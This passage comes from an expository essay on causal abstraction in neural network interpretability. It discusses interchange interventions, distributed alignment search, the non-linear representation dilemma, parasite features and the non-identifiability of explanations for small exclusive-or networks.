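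Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces. Suppose we set both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 5 while the second pair is the same. The two units are equal, so by our reading *B*₁ is 1 and the answer should be yes. But the network adds the two units and treats the total of 10 as a large difference. The output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means no. This doesn't refute the match, because no input of 0s and 1s makes both units 5, and the translation covers only values that can occur. The match therefore doesn't show how the network would behave in states it never normally reaches.

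### What grouping leaves out

Not every grouping of units works. Suppose we assigned *h*₁ and *h*₃ to *B*₁ instead. The inputs 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 both make these units 0, although the values in the first pair differ in one case and match in the other. The match fails because no rule could give the result of the first comparison from *h*₁ and *h*₃ alone.

According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, every grouping combines three operations. We can ignore some variables, as we ignored the second hidden layer. We can merge several variables into one, as we merged *h*₁ and *h*₂. And we can merge several values into one, as when 1, 0 and 0, 1 both count as "different". They connect the merging of values with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would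 have pecked at scarlet too.

A system can have several correct abstractions because we can choose how much detail to leave out. Bubble sort, for example, passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. If we ignore the individual comparisons, we get a series of lists, each at least as well sorted as the last. If we also ignore the passes, we get an unsorted list that causes a sorted one. All three descriptions are correct, as McClamrock's view of Marr's levels would lead us to expect.

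This also helps with the problem of counting causes. Suppose Syst, the system that pronounces words by spelling rules, has two copies of its rule for *b* at the start of a word. We can merge the copies and say that Syst has one rule, as long as we consider only changes to both copies at once. If we also want to know what happens when one copy changes, we need a description with two rules. Both descriptions meet the condition, so we don't have to decide which gives the true number of rules.

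### Re-describing the activations first

Training rarely produces a network as tidy as the one that Geiger and colleagues designed. Usually each unit has a role in several variables at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a very small network to show how this can hide an algorithm. The network decides whether two inputs are both 1. With its weights rounded, its two hidden units are

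*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and its answer is yes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. The total is 1.88 when both inputs are 1, and never more than 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

A natural algorithm for this task stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then answers yes if both are 1. Suppose we pair the first variable with *h*₁ and the second with *h*₂. For the base input 0, 1 the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94. For the source input 1, 1 they are 0.60 and 1.28. If we copy *h*₁ from the source run into the base run, the total becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network's answer is still no. The match fails because the same swap in the algorithm makes both variables 1, which changes its answer to yes.

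The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. If we plot the two inputs as a point on a plane, the hidden layer just turns that point through 20 degrees about the origin. We can turn it back again by calculating

*v*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ and *v*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂,

which recovers the original inputs. If we now swap *v*₁ instead of *h*₁, the base's values change from 0, 1 to 1, 1. Turning these forward again gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28, whose total is 1.88, and the answer is yes. The algorithm was there all along, but neither unit on its own corresponded to either of its variables.

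In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call a reversible function that re-describes activations in this way an *alignment map*, and Geiger and colleagues call it a translation. Because the function is reversible, it loses no information, and the experimenter can always convert a change in the new numbers into a change in the network. Sutter and colleagues require it to work on one layer at a time, so that it can't mix early activations with late ones. Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if some re-description of the system, followed by a grouping, makes the algorithm an abstraction of it.

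### A circuit with no part for the second comparison

Geiger and colleagues then consider a harder case, another circuit for the same task. One part, *D*₁, compares the first pair, as *B*₁ did. Another part, *D*₂, takes all four inputs and computes the final answer in a single step, and the output copies *D*₂. Nothing in the circuit depends on *D*₁, and no separate part compares the second pair.

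But *D*₁ and *D*₂ together reveal the result of the missing comparison. The second pair is the same exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal:

| Case | *D*₁ | *D*₂ | *B*₁ = *D*₁ | *B*₂ = 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first pair different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second pair different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both pairs different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

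The last two columns re-describe the two before them. The re-description is reversible, since we can recover *D*₂ by checking whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

How to intervene on *B*₂ is less obvious, because the circuit has no such part. To set *B*₂ to a value *b*, we leave *D*₁ alone and replace the function that *D*₂ computes with "is the first comparison equal to *b*?" For example, the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 normally give the answer yes. If we set *B*₂ to 0, *D*₂ checks whether the first comparison gives 0. It gives 1, so the answer becomes no. The original algorithm gives the same answer, because *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is now 0. Similarly, to set *B*₁ to *b*, we fix *D*₁ at *b* and make *D*₂ compute "is the second comparison equal to *b*?"

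Flipping *D*₁ alone does not change the answer, because nothing depends on *D*₁. The algorithm also predicts no change. Under the re-description, flipping *D*₁ flips both *B*₁ and *B*₂, so whether they are equal does not change. The unchanged answer is therefore not a counterexample, even though the first comparison is supposed to matter.

Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people will feel strongly that this circuit doesn't really follow the two-comparison algorithm. They are still inclined to say that it implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the re-description lets an experimenter control the circuit perfectly in the algorithm's terms and change either comparison without disturbing the other. They trace the contrary feeling to our ideas about good explanation. If a child solved the task as this circuit does, we might not want to explain the child's success by saying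 that the child represents whether the two faces match.

One might object that the match depends too much on what the experimenter adds. To set *B*₁ to 1, the experimenter has to make *D*₂ compare the second pair, which no part of the circuit did separately before. A defender can reply that the new function comes directly from the old one, because whenever the first pair is the same, *D*₂ already gives yes if the second pair is the same and no if it isn't. This is true, but it makes the match look too easy to achieve. *D*₂ contributes only the right answer, and *D*₁ has no effect on anything, so the circuit seems to have hardly any inner steps for the algorithm to describe.

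Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard, which requires each step of an explanation to match the network's inner mechanisms and be "locatable" in its layers. The circuit would presumably fail this test, because the second comparison can't be located in any layer. The choice of standard matters because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm.

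### Searching for a match in a trained network

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which re-description to use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives the name "what-then-where" to the strategy of choosing an algorithm first and then looking for its variables in the network. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, is a method of this kind. It usually looks only for rotations, which are like the 20-degree turn but can involve hundreds of activations at once. It works as follows:

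1. Train a network to do a task, and then freeze its weights.
2. Write a candidate algorithm as a causal model. Choose a layer of the network, and decide how many of the rotated activations to assign to each of the algorithm's inner variables.
3. Choose many combinations of base and source inputs. For each one, use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after the swap.
4. Start with some rotation. Run the network on the base and the source, rotate both sets of activations, copy the numbers assigned to the variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
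5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the answers agree more often, and repeat steps 4 and 5 many times. Only the rotation changes, never the network.
6. Calculate how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's after a swap.

The result of step 6 is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = number of swaps after which the answers agree ÷ number of swaps tried.

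On a task with equal numbers of yes and no answers, random guessing would score about 0.5. A score of 1 for every variable, over all possible swaps, means interventions on the network and on the algorithm always have the same effect on the answer. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the score is the ordinary measure of how well the network fits the algorithm.

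A rotation can only add and subtract multiples of the activations. It can't compute whether two arbitrary objects are the same, so if a search among rotations finds the result of that comparison, the network must have done most of the computation. That is a good reason to start with rotations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method more generally, allowing any reversible function that can be learned, and sets aside some of the transformed activations for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

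The original method also requires researchers to find by trial and error how many numbers each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to a language model called Alpaca, adds a way to learn this during the search.

### The same-or-different network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested their method on Premack's task. They trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, with a random list of numbers standing for each object. The network answered perfectly even for objects that weren't in its training data, so it can't have relied on a stored list of answers. But nothing in its weights indicated whether it compared the two pairs separately.

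They searched for three algorithms, all of which solve the task. One makes both comparisons and then compares the results. Another works out only the first comparison as a separate step. The third just keeps a record of the first object, and leaves all the comparing to the final step. They also looked for the two-comparison algorithm without any rotation, first by trying many groups of neighbouring units, and then by using the whole units closest to the rotation they had learned. The scores were as follows, with ranges covering networks of two sizes and different numbers of activations per variable:

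| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons, learned rotation | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| First comparison only, learned rotation | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Record of the first object, learned rotation | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Both comparisons, groups of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both comparisons, whole units closest to the rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

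With the right rotation, the first layer matches the two-comparison algorithm perfectly or almost perfectly. Without one, the algorithm scores only 0.60 or 0.73, so a researcher who looked only at whole units would probably have concluded that the network worked in some other way. The scores are much lower in the second layer and close to chance in the third, as we would expect if the network makes the comparisons early and then combines them so that they are no longer separate.

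All three algorithms give the same answers as the network on every input. Yet the one that records only the first object does no better than chance when we intervene on the first layer. The algorithm with only the first comparison does well, but it isn't really a rival to the two-comparison algorithm, because it is the same algorithm with *B*₂ ignored. Interventions can therefore sometimes distinguish algorithms that give identical answers.

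The numbers warrant caution because they are the best of three attempts and come from the same swaps that the researchers used to learn the rotation. Reusing the swaps probably matters little, because a rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable numbers and a rotation of 32 has 496, which would make it hard to memorise the answers to 640,000 training examples.

The search might also be powerful enough to find an algorithm that isn't there. To check this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, which do the task no better than chance. The search couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. A high score is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence in a trained network with 16 or 32 units per layer, but it is weaker evidence when the layer is very large.

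The researchers also checked whether the state they had found was the result of a comparison. A network could instead store both objects and compare them later. Swapping everything it stored would then have the same effect as swapping the result, and the score would be just as high. So they ran a second search inside the activations for the first comparison, looking for the identity of the first object. It scored 0.50 or 0.51, which is chance. The network seems to keep whether the two objects are the same and discard their identities.

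The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The algorithm works out whether the first word implies the second, and reverses the verdict if the sentence contains a negation. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But the second search found the identity of a word inside the state for "the first word implies the second", with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the state is a "data structure" holding the two words. A perfect score therefore shows that swapping a state has the effects the algorithm predicts, but not that the network has already worked out the value the algorithm assigns to that state.

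### What the inner states stand for

The condition so far covers only causes, not whether a system's states must also stand for something. Geiger and colleagues treat the condition as necessary and leave open whether some kinds of implementation require more. But they argue that, in many cases, once a state has the right causal role, it is clear what the state represents.

Suppose *A*₃ and *A*₄ already stand for the expressions on two faces, and *C* for yes or no. Then *B*₂ seems to represent whether the expressions match, and it meets all three of Harding's conditions. It carries information about the expressions, because it is 1 exactly when they match. The circuit uses that information to reach its answer. And *B*₂ can be wrong, since we could set it to 0 while both faces are smiling, which would also make the final answer wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that whatever corresponds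 to *B*₂ in a detailed system inherits this content. In the thirteen-unit network, *h*₃ and *h*₄ together represent whether the expressions match.

The network can match the algorithm without containing a statement of it. The activations of *h*₃ and *h*₄ are data, like the carry in a calculator, and the weights implement the rule "compare the two results". So the account meets Fodor's later requirement that a computation needs represented data.

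Some of the representations are strange, however. In the trained network, a set of directions in the space of activations represents the first comparison, rather than any particular unit. For the circuit with no part for the second comparison, Geiger and colleagues say that we would have to think of the representation in terms of an operation on the circuit, such as replacing the function that *D*₂ computes. They accept this as indirect but causally meaningful. It differs from what most people mean by an inner state that stands for something, and a critic could reasonably take it as a sign that the condition is too easy to meet.

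On this account, an inner state has its content because of its place in an algorithm that the system implements. We therefore can't first determine what the state represents and then use that to decide which algorithm is correct. If the rules for alignment maps are too loose, we will attribute too many representations to a network, as well as too many algorithms.

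## Whether a match can be found for any algorithm

If the rules for matching are loose enough, every system matches every algorithm, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it matches one. Philosophers first raised this problem using rocks and walls as examples. It reappeared in 2025 as a theorem about neural networks.

### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. He was attacking the view that having a mind means running the right program. If even a rock runs that program, running it can't be what gives people minds.

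The argument works by labelling. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because heat, light and gravity keep changing it slightly. Suppose we want a rock to add 27 and 35 by column addition. We record its state in each of three successive minutes, call the states *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, and then write a key:

| Minute | State of the rock | What we say it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r*₁ | 7 and 5 give 2, carry 1 |
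| 2 | *r*₂ | 2, 3 and the carry give 6 |
| 3 | *r*₃ | The answer is 62 |

Under this key, the rock goes through the steps of column addition in the right order. A program that returns to an earlier state is no harder to match. If the program switches a light on, off and on again, we let "on" mean "*r*₁ or *r*₃".

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because it had so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same structure as the program. He concluded that running a program is not a physical feature of an object, and that observers read programs into things.

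In both cases, whoever writes the key must already know how the program runs. The rock supplies only a series of states that we can tell apart. The key also can't be reused for another sum. If we had wanted 27 + 36, the rock would have gone through the same three states, and we would have needed a new key to get 63.

### Inputs that did not occur, and separate parts

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. A program specifies what a machine would do from every state and with every input, including those that never occur, but Putnam's key covers only the states the rock actually went through. On a slightly warmer day, the rock would have been in states that the key doesn't include.

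Chalmers also shows that this requirement is too weak by itself, because an object can meet it with little more than a clock and a lasting record of its input. Suppose we chalk a sum of two two-digit numbers on the rock and put a watch beside it. There are 8,100 such sums, so we write a key with 24,300 entries, one for each sum at each of the three minutes. The entry for "27 + 36 in chalk, minute 3" is 63. The rock still isn't adding, even though the key covers every input in advance.

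Chalmers therefore requires the parts to match as well. He describes programs as *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of components, such as the digits and the carry. Each component must have its own physical part, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A technician can change the carry in a calculator without changing the digits, but nobody can do this in the chalked rock, because it has no separate part for the carry.

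Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, arguing that over a limited time every object open to its surroundings implements the *trace* of a program, meaning the series of states the program goes through on one particular run. Bishop is writing about the mind, and it does seem odd that whether someone is in pain now should depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. The point is weaker for algorithms, because saying that a calculator uses column addition is partly saying what it would do with inputs it was not given, such as 27 + 36.

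Chalmers's account is close to causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues offer as a more precise version of the same idea. But they also allow alignment maps. The same-or-different network matched the two-comparison algorithm only with such a map. If any map is allowed, a match can again be found for any algorithm, as it could for the rock.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that an alignment map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

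- It is possible to list the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give it outright, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own unit, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
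- The network already does the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, almost certainly lose no information when their weights are still random. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations.

The theorem applies only when the algorithm and the network give the same answers, so it doesn't imply that a network that adds also plays chess. It does imply that a large enough network for summing the numbers from 1 to *n* implements both the adding method and the multiplying method. Implementing an algorithm would then require hardly more than giving the same answers as it does, and the view that a matching causal structure is enough would reduce to the view that capturing the behaviour is enough.

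The map always exists. Suppose, for example, that we want to find the carry in one layer of a network that adds two numbers. We can build the map in two stages.

1. Give each set of activations that an input can produce a code, which is a list of numbers of the same length. Choose the codes so that every number in a code identifies the whole input by itself. This is possible because no two inputs share their activations and there are far more decimals than inputs. Now pick one position in the code and call it "the carry". Since the number there identifies the input, we can work out from it whether there is a carry.
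2. Take the code for 27 + 35 and replace its carry number with the one from 21 + 34, which has no carry. No input produces this mixed code, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The mixed code still tells us both sums, so we can work out that column addition would now give 52. We choose some activations from which the rest of the network answers 52, taking care never to use the same ones twice.

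If we do this for every mixed code, the network gives the predicted answer after every swap, because we built the map to make it do so. The map is in effect a much better version of Putnam's key, since it covers inputs that did not occur and gives the carry a part of its own, though only in the code. Whoever makes the map needs complete knowledge of the network and has to run the algorithm to find the right answer for each swap. The map also need not be smooth, so almost identical activations can receive very different codes. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme *overfitting*, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it may be useless for others.

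### Matching networks that can't do the task

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from examples. They returned to Premack's same-or-different task with a three-layer network of sixteen units per layer. For the non-linear maps, they used a second, reversible neural network to transform the first network's activations. They then measured interchange intervention accuracy on swaps they had not used to learn the map.

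With rotations, the scores fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the original experiment. With a ten-layer non-linear map, they were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer gave evidence that the network makes its comparisons early. The most complex maps also scored over 80%, far above chance, on a network with random weights that had not learned to compare anything.

The one exception was the algorithm that only keeps a record of the first object, which scored about 50% with every kind of map. Its map could reach 99% on its own training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but never more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, which suggests that the map was too small. Geiger and colleagues remark that even large reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps, but that seems to be true only of this algorithm.

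Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name. Otherwise, it outputs the first. Changing that variable in the example should change the output from Juana to Kristi.

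The models had 31, 70, 160 or 410 million weights, and only the two larger sizes learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes perfectly or almost perfectly. It also matched the two smaller sizes after full training, although less closely than before training. These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that give the right answers.

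The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training began. Linear maps gave nearly perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance did.

When Sutter and colleagues learned the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model probably encoded facts about particular names, a milder form of what the proof does with every input.

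### Allowing only linear maps

The easiest way to block the theorem is to forbid the maps it uses, for example by allowing only rotations. A rotation can't assign an arbitrary code to each input, so it can't carry out the theorem's construction. It remains to be shown whether a search limited to rotations finds the right algorithm when there is one.

Sutter and colleagues tested this by training networks to use a known algorithm. In the task, the answer is yes if the middle of three pairs of objects matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm, "And-Or-And", checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then answers yes if either is true. Another, "And-Or", checks the middle pair on its own and answers yes if it matches and at least one outer pair does too. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

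In a network trained to use And-Or-And, that algorithm scored perfectly in the relevant layer under linear maps, while And-Or scored about 0.75. In a network trained to use And-Or, that algorithm scored perfectly under linear maps, while And-Or-And scored about 0.65. Both algorithms scored perfectly or nearly perfectly in both networks under non-linear maps. This is good evidence for preferring linear maps, though the training had placed the inner variables in whole units, from which they are easy to recover with a linear map.

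A network that learns its own way of storing a variable might not store it linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored each symbol's position in the size of a signal, so that the positions were nested like the layers of an onion. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a large pretrained language model. If one exists, a rule that allows only linear maps will exclude a real algorithm.

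A more serious problem is that linear maps can also find algorithms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. If we add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female, and connect it to nothing, the model behaves exactly as before.

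Let *g* be the new unit's activation, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let *s* be the activation that controls the verb, so that the model writes "are" when *s* is above 0 and "is" when it is below. Suppose *s* is −0.5 for any singular subject. Now re-describe the two numbers as

*v* = *g* + *s* and *w* = *g* − *s*.

For "the man", *v* is −1.5 and *w* is −0.5. For "the woman", *v* is 0.5. If we copy *v* from "the woman" into "the man" and convert back, *s* = (*v* − *w*)/2 = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the model writes "the man are". The map has combined a number that nothing uses with one that controls the verb, which makes it look as if the model makes verbs plural for women.

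Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found a map under which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to two of the rotated numbers. Rotations alone had a much less reliable effect.

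Nobody would propose that rule of grammar, so finding it does little harm. Their other case is more worrying because researchers had thought a language model might plausibly use the variable involved, the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, gets 99.1% of such sums right. Using the same slightly enlarged class of maps, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a "carry" they could swap between sums. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81, and in the best layer such swaps usually had the predicted effect.

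But the map had combined two directions at right angles. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers deleted both directions from that layer, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with about 99.1% when they deleted random pairs of directions. The model therefore seems able to add without this "carry", though this isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. By contrast, when the same researchers looked at real agreement between subjects and verbs, they found that the direction separating singular from plural subjects could line up with the one that controlled the verb.

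So a restriction to linear maps excludes the theorem's construction but not every false match. One could restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that can't increase the length of any vector. Such a limit would stop a map from amplifying a small difference until it changed the output, but it would still allow a false match that needs only a rotation, since rotations leave lengths unchanged.

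### Penalising complicated maps

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but give a match less weight when it needs a more complicated map. The training results give this some support. An eight-layer map could match the Pythia model at any point in training, but one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only after more training. The simplest map that works is therefore some evidence of what a network has learned.

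One version of the idea, which resembles Dennett's test for real patterns, would count the length of the map as part of the length of the description. The map in the proof needs an entry for every input and every mixed code, so it would be longer than a list of the network's answers and would fail the test. The description of a rotation stays the same length however many inputs there are.

It is hard to decide how much a map's complexity should count against it. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to judge, for example, whether a score of 0.95 with a rotation is better evidence than 1.00 with a two-layer map. They call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and point out that researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small programs that learn to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from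 the activations. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit this, including description length, but did not agree on one.

If a type of map scores as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its score on the trained network is no evidence of a learned algorithm. Comparing the two scores would have caught most of the false matches with untrained networks. It wouldn't have caught the parasitic carry if, as seems likely, Llama got the two directions from training.

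### Demanding natural parts

Many people will feel that the problem with the rock example is its labels. "*r*₁ or *r*₃" isn't a natural way to group the states of a rock, and the codes in the proof aren't a natural way to divide up a network. Geiger and colleagues consider requiring the parts to be natural, but note that the ability to control a system can't be the only test of naturalness, because the theorem's map gives perfect control.

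The requirement also has to admit the cases we want. A rotated direction spread over sixteen units, for example, doesn't look natural either. One defence is that each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can respond to a direction in a single step. That is a reasonable account of why directions might be natural parts, but it doesn't exclude parasites, because a parasite may join two natural directions through an unnatural link that the map supplies.

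Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a more exact result for the case where we already have a correct match and each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to its own block of numbers in the network. The match is certain to survive if we re-describe the numbers within each block in any reversible way and then move the numbers around, provided we keep track of which block each came from. Any re-description that mixes the blocks in some other way will spoil at least one possible match.

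Their simplest example has two variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each 0 or 1 and each a block of its own. Let *Y*₁ be 1 if *X*₁ and *X*₂ differ and 0 if they are equal, and let *Y*₂ equal *X*₂. We can recover the old values from the new ones, so no information is lost. But setting *X*₁ to 0 now means copying *Y*₂ into *Y*₁, so a simple intervention on one part has become an operation that involves both. Finding the value of *X*₁ also requires both *Y*₁ and *Y*₂.

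The circuit with no part for the second comparison relied on the same kind of mixing, because its missing variable was 1 exactly when its two real parts were equal. If those two parts are the natural blocks, the result of Zaghw and colleagues helps explain why the match feels like a cheat. Still, a re-description that mixes blocks can preserve a particular match, so mixing alone doesn't prove that a match is false.

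The result also starts from a match already known to be correct. It shows how to keep the parts intact, but not how to choose them. In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data, and kept the five that did so accurately. They could edit a block in one network and transfer the edit to the other four with roughly the intended effect, but they had used labelled examples to find out what each block stood for.

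### Demanding independent evidence of representation

Another proposal is to ask first what a system's states represent, and to accept an algorithm only if its variables correspond to those representations. No state of the rock represents a carry, so the rock isn't doing column addition. This goes back to Fodor's later claim that a computation needs represented data.

The evidence would have to come from something other than the match. In the map from the proof, the number we call "the carry" identifies the whole input, so it contains full information about the carry. Swapping it changes the answer in the right way, so the network appears to use that information. Setting it wrongly can also produce a wrong answer. A researcher who tested Harding's three conditions through this map would probably conclude that the network represents the carry, and would reach the same conclusion about the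 variables of every rival algorithm.

A calculator's design gives independent evidence that a certain wire represents the carry, because engineers built the wire to hold it. A trained network has no such designer. Training selects for right answers, which may show what the outputs are for, but not what the intermediate states are for. Deleting a state and checking whether the network still gets the right answers, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with Llama, is more promising because it tests whether normal performance depends on that state. This method is better at casting doubt on a representation than at establishing one, since a state can be necessary for addition without representing a carry.

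### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a system implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. For them, the interesting question is which of these implementations explain what the system does.

They give the same reason they gave for accepting the circuit with no part for the second comparison. Even the theorem's strange map lets an experimenter, in principle, control the network in the algorithm's terms. They compare the theorem to older results showing that any system that succeeds at a certain kind of task must contain a corresponding structure. People usually treat those results as discoveries rather than as signs that something has gone wrong.

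The comparison is fair but limited, and the control is less impressive than it sounds. To use the map in the proof, someone must already have worked out the algorithm's answer for every swap and found activations that produce it. Someone who knew that much could make the network give any answer without mentioning an algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues agree that such a match explains little. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than understand one fixed set of inputs and outputs. For that, it matters whether the algorithm's variables correspond to states the system relies on. For example, the test with new names separated the trained Pythia model from the untrained one without any rule about which maps to allow.

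The extra condition can go into the definition of "implement" or of "explain", and the choice is largely a matter of convenience. Without the condition, "implement" has an exact meaning, but "this network implements column addition" could then be true of any large enough network that adds. A researcher who reports a match therefore also has to report what kind of map was needed to find it.

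## Whether experiments on internal states can single out one algorithm

Limits on alignment maps exclude many false matches, but several algorithms may still pass the same test. An explanation of a network is *identifiable*, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the agreed criteria. In a very small network, researchers can check this by testing every explanation of a certain kind.

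### One small network with 45,000 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1, and 0 otherwise. Several methods compute this. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another checks whether *A* is 1 without *B*, and whether *B* is 1 without *A*.

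The researchers first removed units and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 subnetworks that still got every answer right on their own. They then tried to read each remaining unit as a logic gate, an operation such as "and" or "or" on values of 0 and 1. Each subnetwork had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in total across all 85.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with just two algorithms for exclusive-or and trying to pair their inner variables with groups of units. They found 159 pairings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The pairings used whole units, without re-describing the activations first, so the theorem on unrestricted maps doesn't explain the result.

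Some of the readings multiply because certain combinations of values never occur. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one subnetwork from a similar network. In half of them, a unit *P* is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and a unit *Q* is 1 only when both inputs are 0. A later unit receives *P* and *Q*, and two of the gates that fit it are "*P* or *Q*" and "copy *P*":

| Inputs | *P* | *Q* | "*P* or *Q*" | "Copy *P*" |
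|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two gates disagree only when *P* is 0 and *Q* is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0 at the same time. An experimenter could force this combination by intervening, so evidence could decide between the gates, but the readings were only required to fit ordinary runs. Changing the threshold that separates 0 from 1 produces other readings. If activations above 0.777 count as 1, the later unit computes "*P* or *Q*", but if the threshold is 0.987, the same unit computes "*P* but not *Q*".

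The totals also count some differences that hardly matter. The researchers tested 56 formulas for exclusive-or on the similar network, and four matched it. One of the four amounts to "at least one, and not both". Another amounts to "not (both or neither)", which is nearly the same method with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps.

Even so, there are too many explanations to dismiss as relabelling, and the number grows quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of subnetwork readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one subnetwork reading.

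Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per layer to compute up to six different gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no significant change beyond that. A network that performs several tasks presumably has less spare capacity to support alternative explanations. This gives some hope for large models, which perform many tasks, but they also have far more units.

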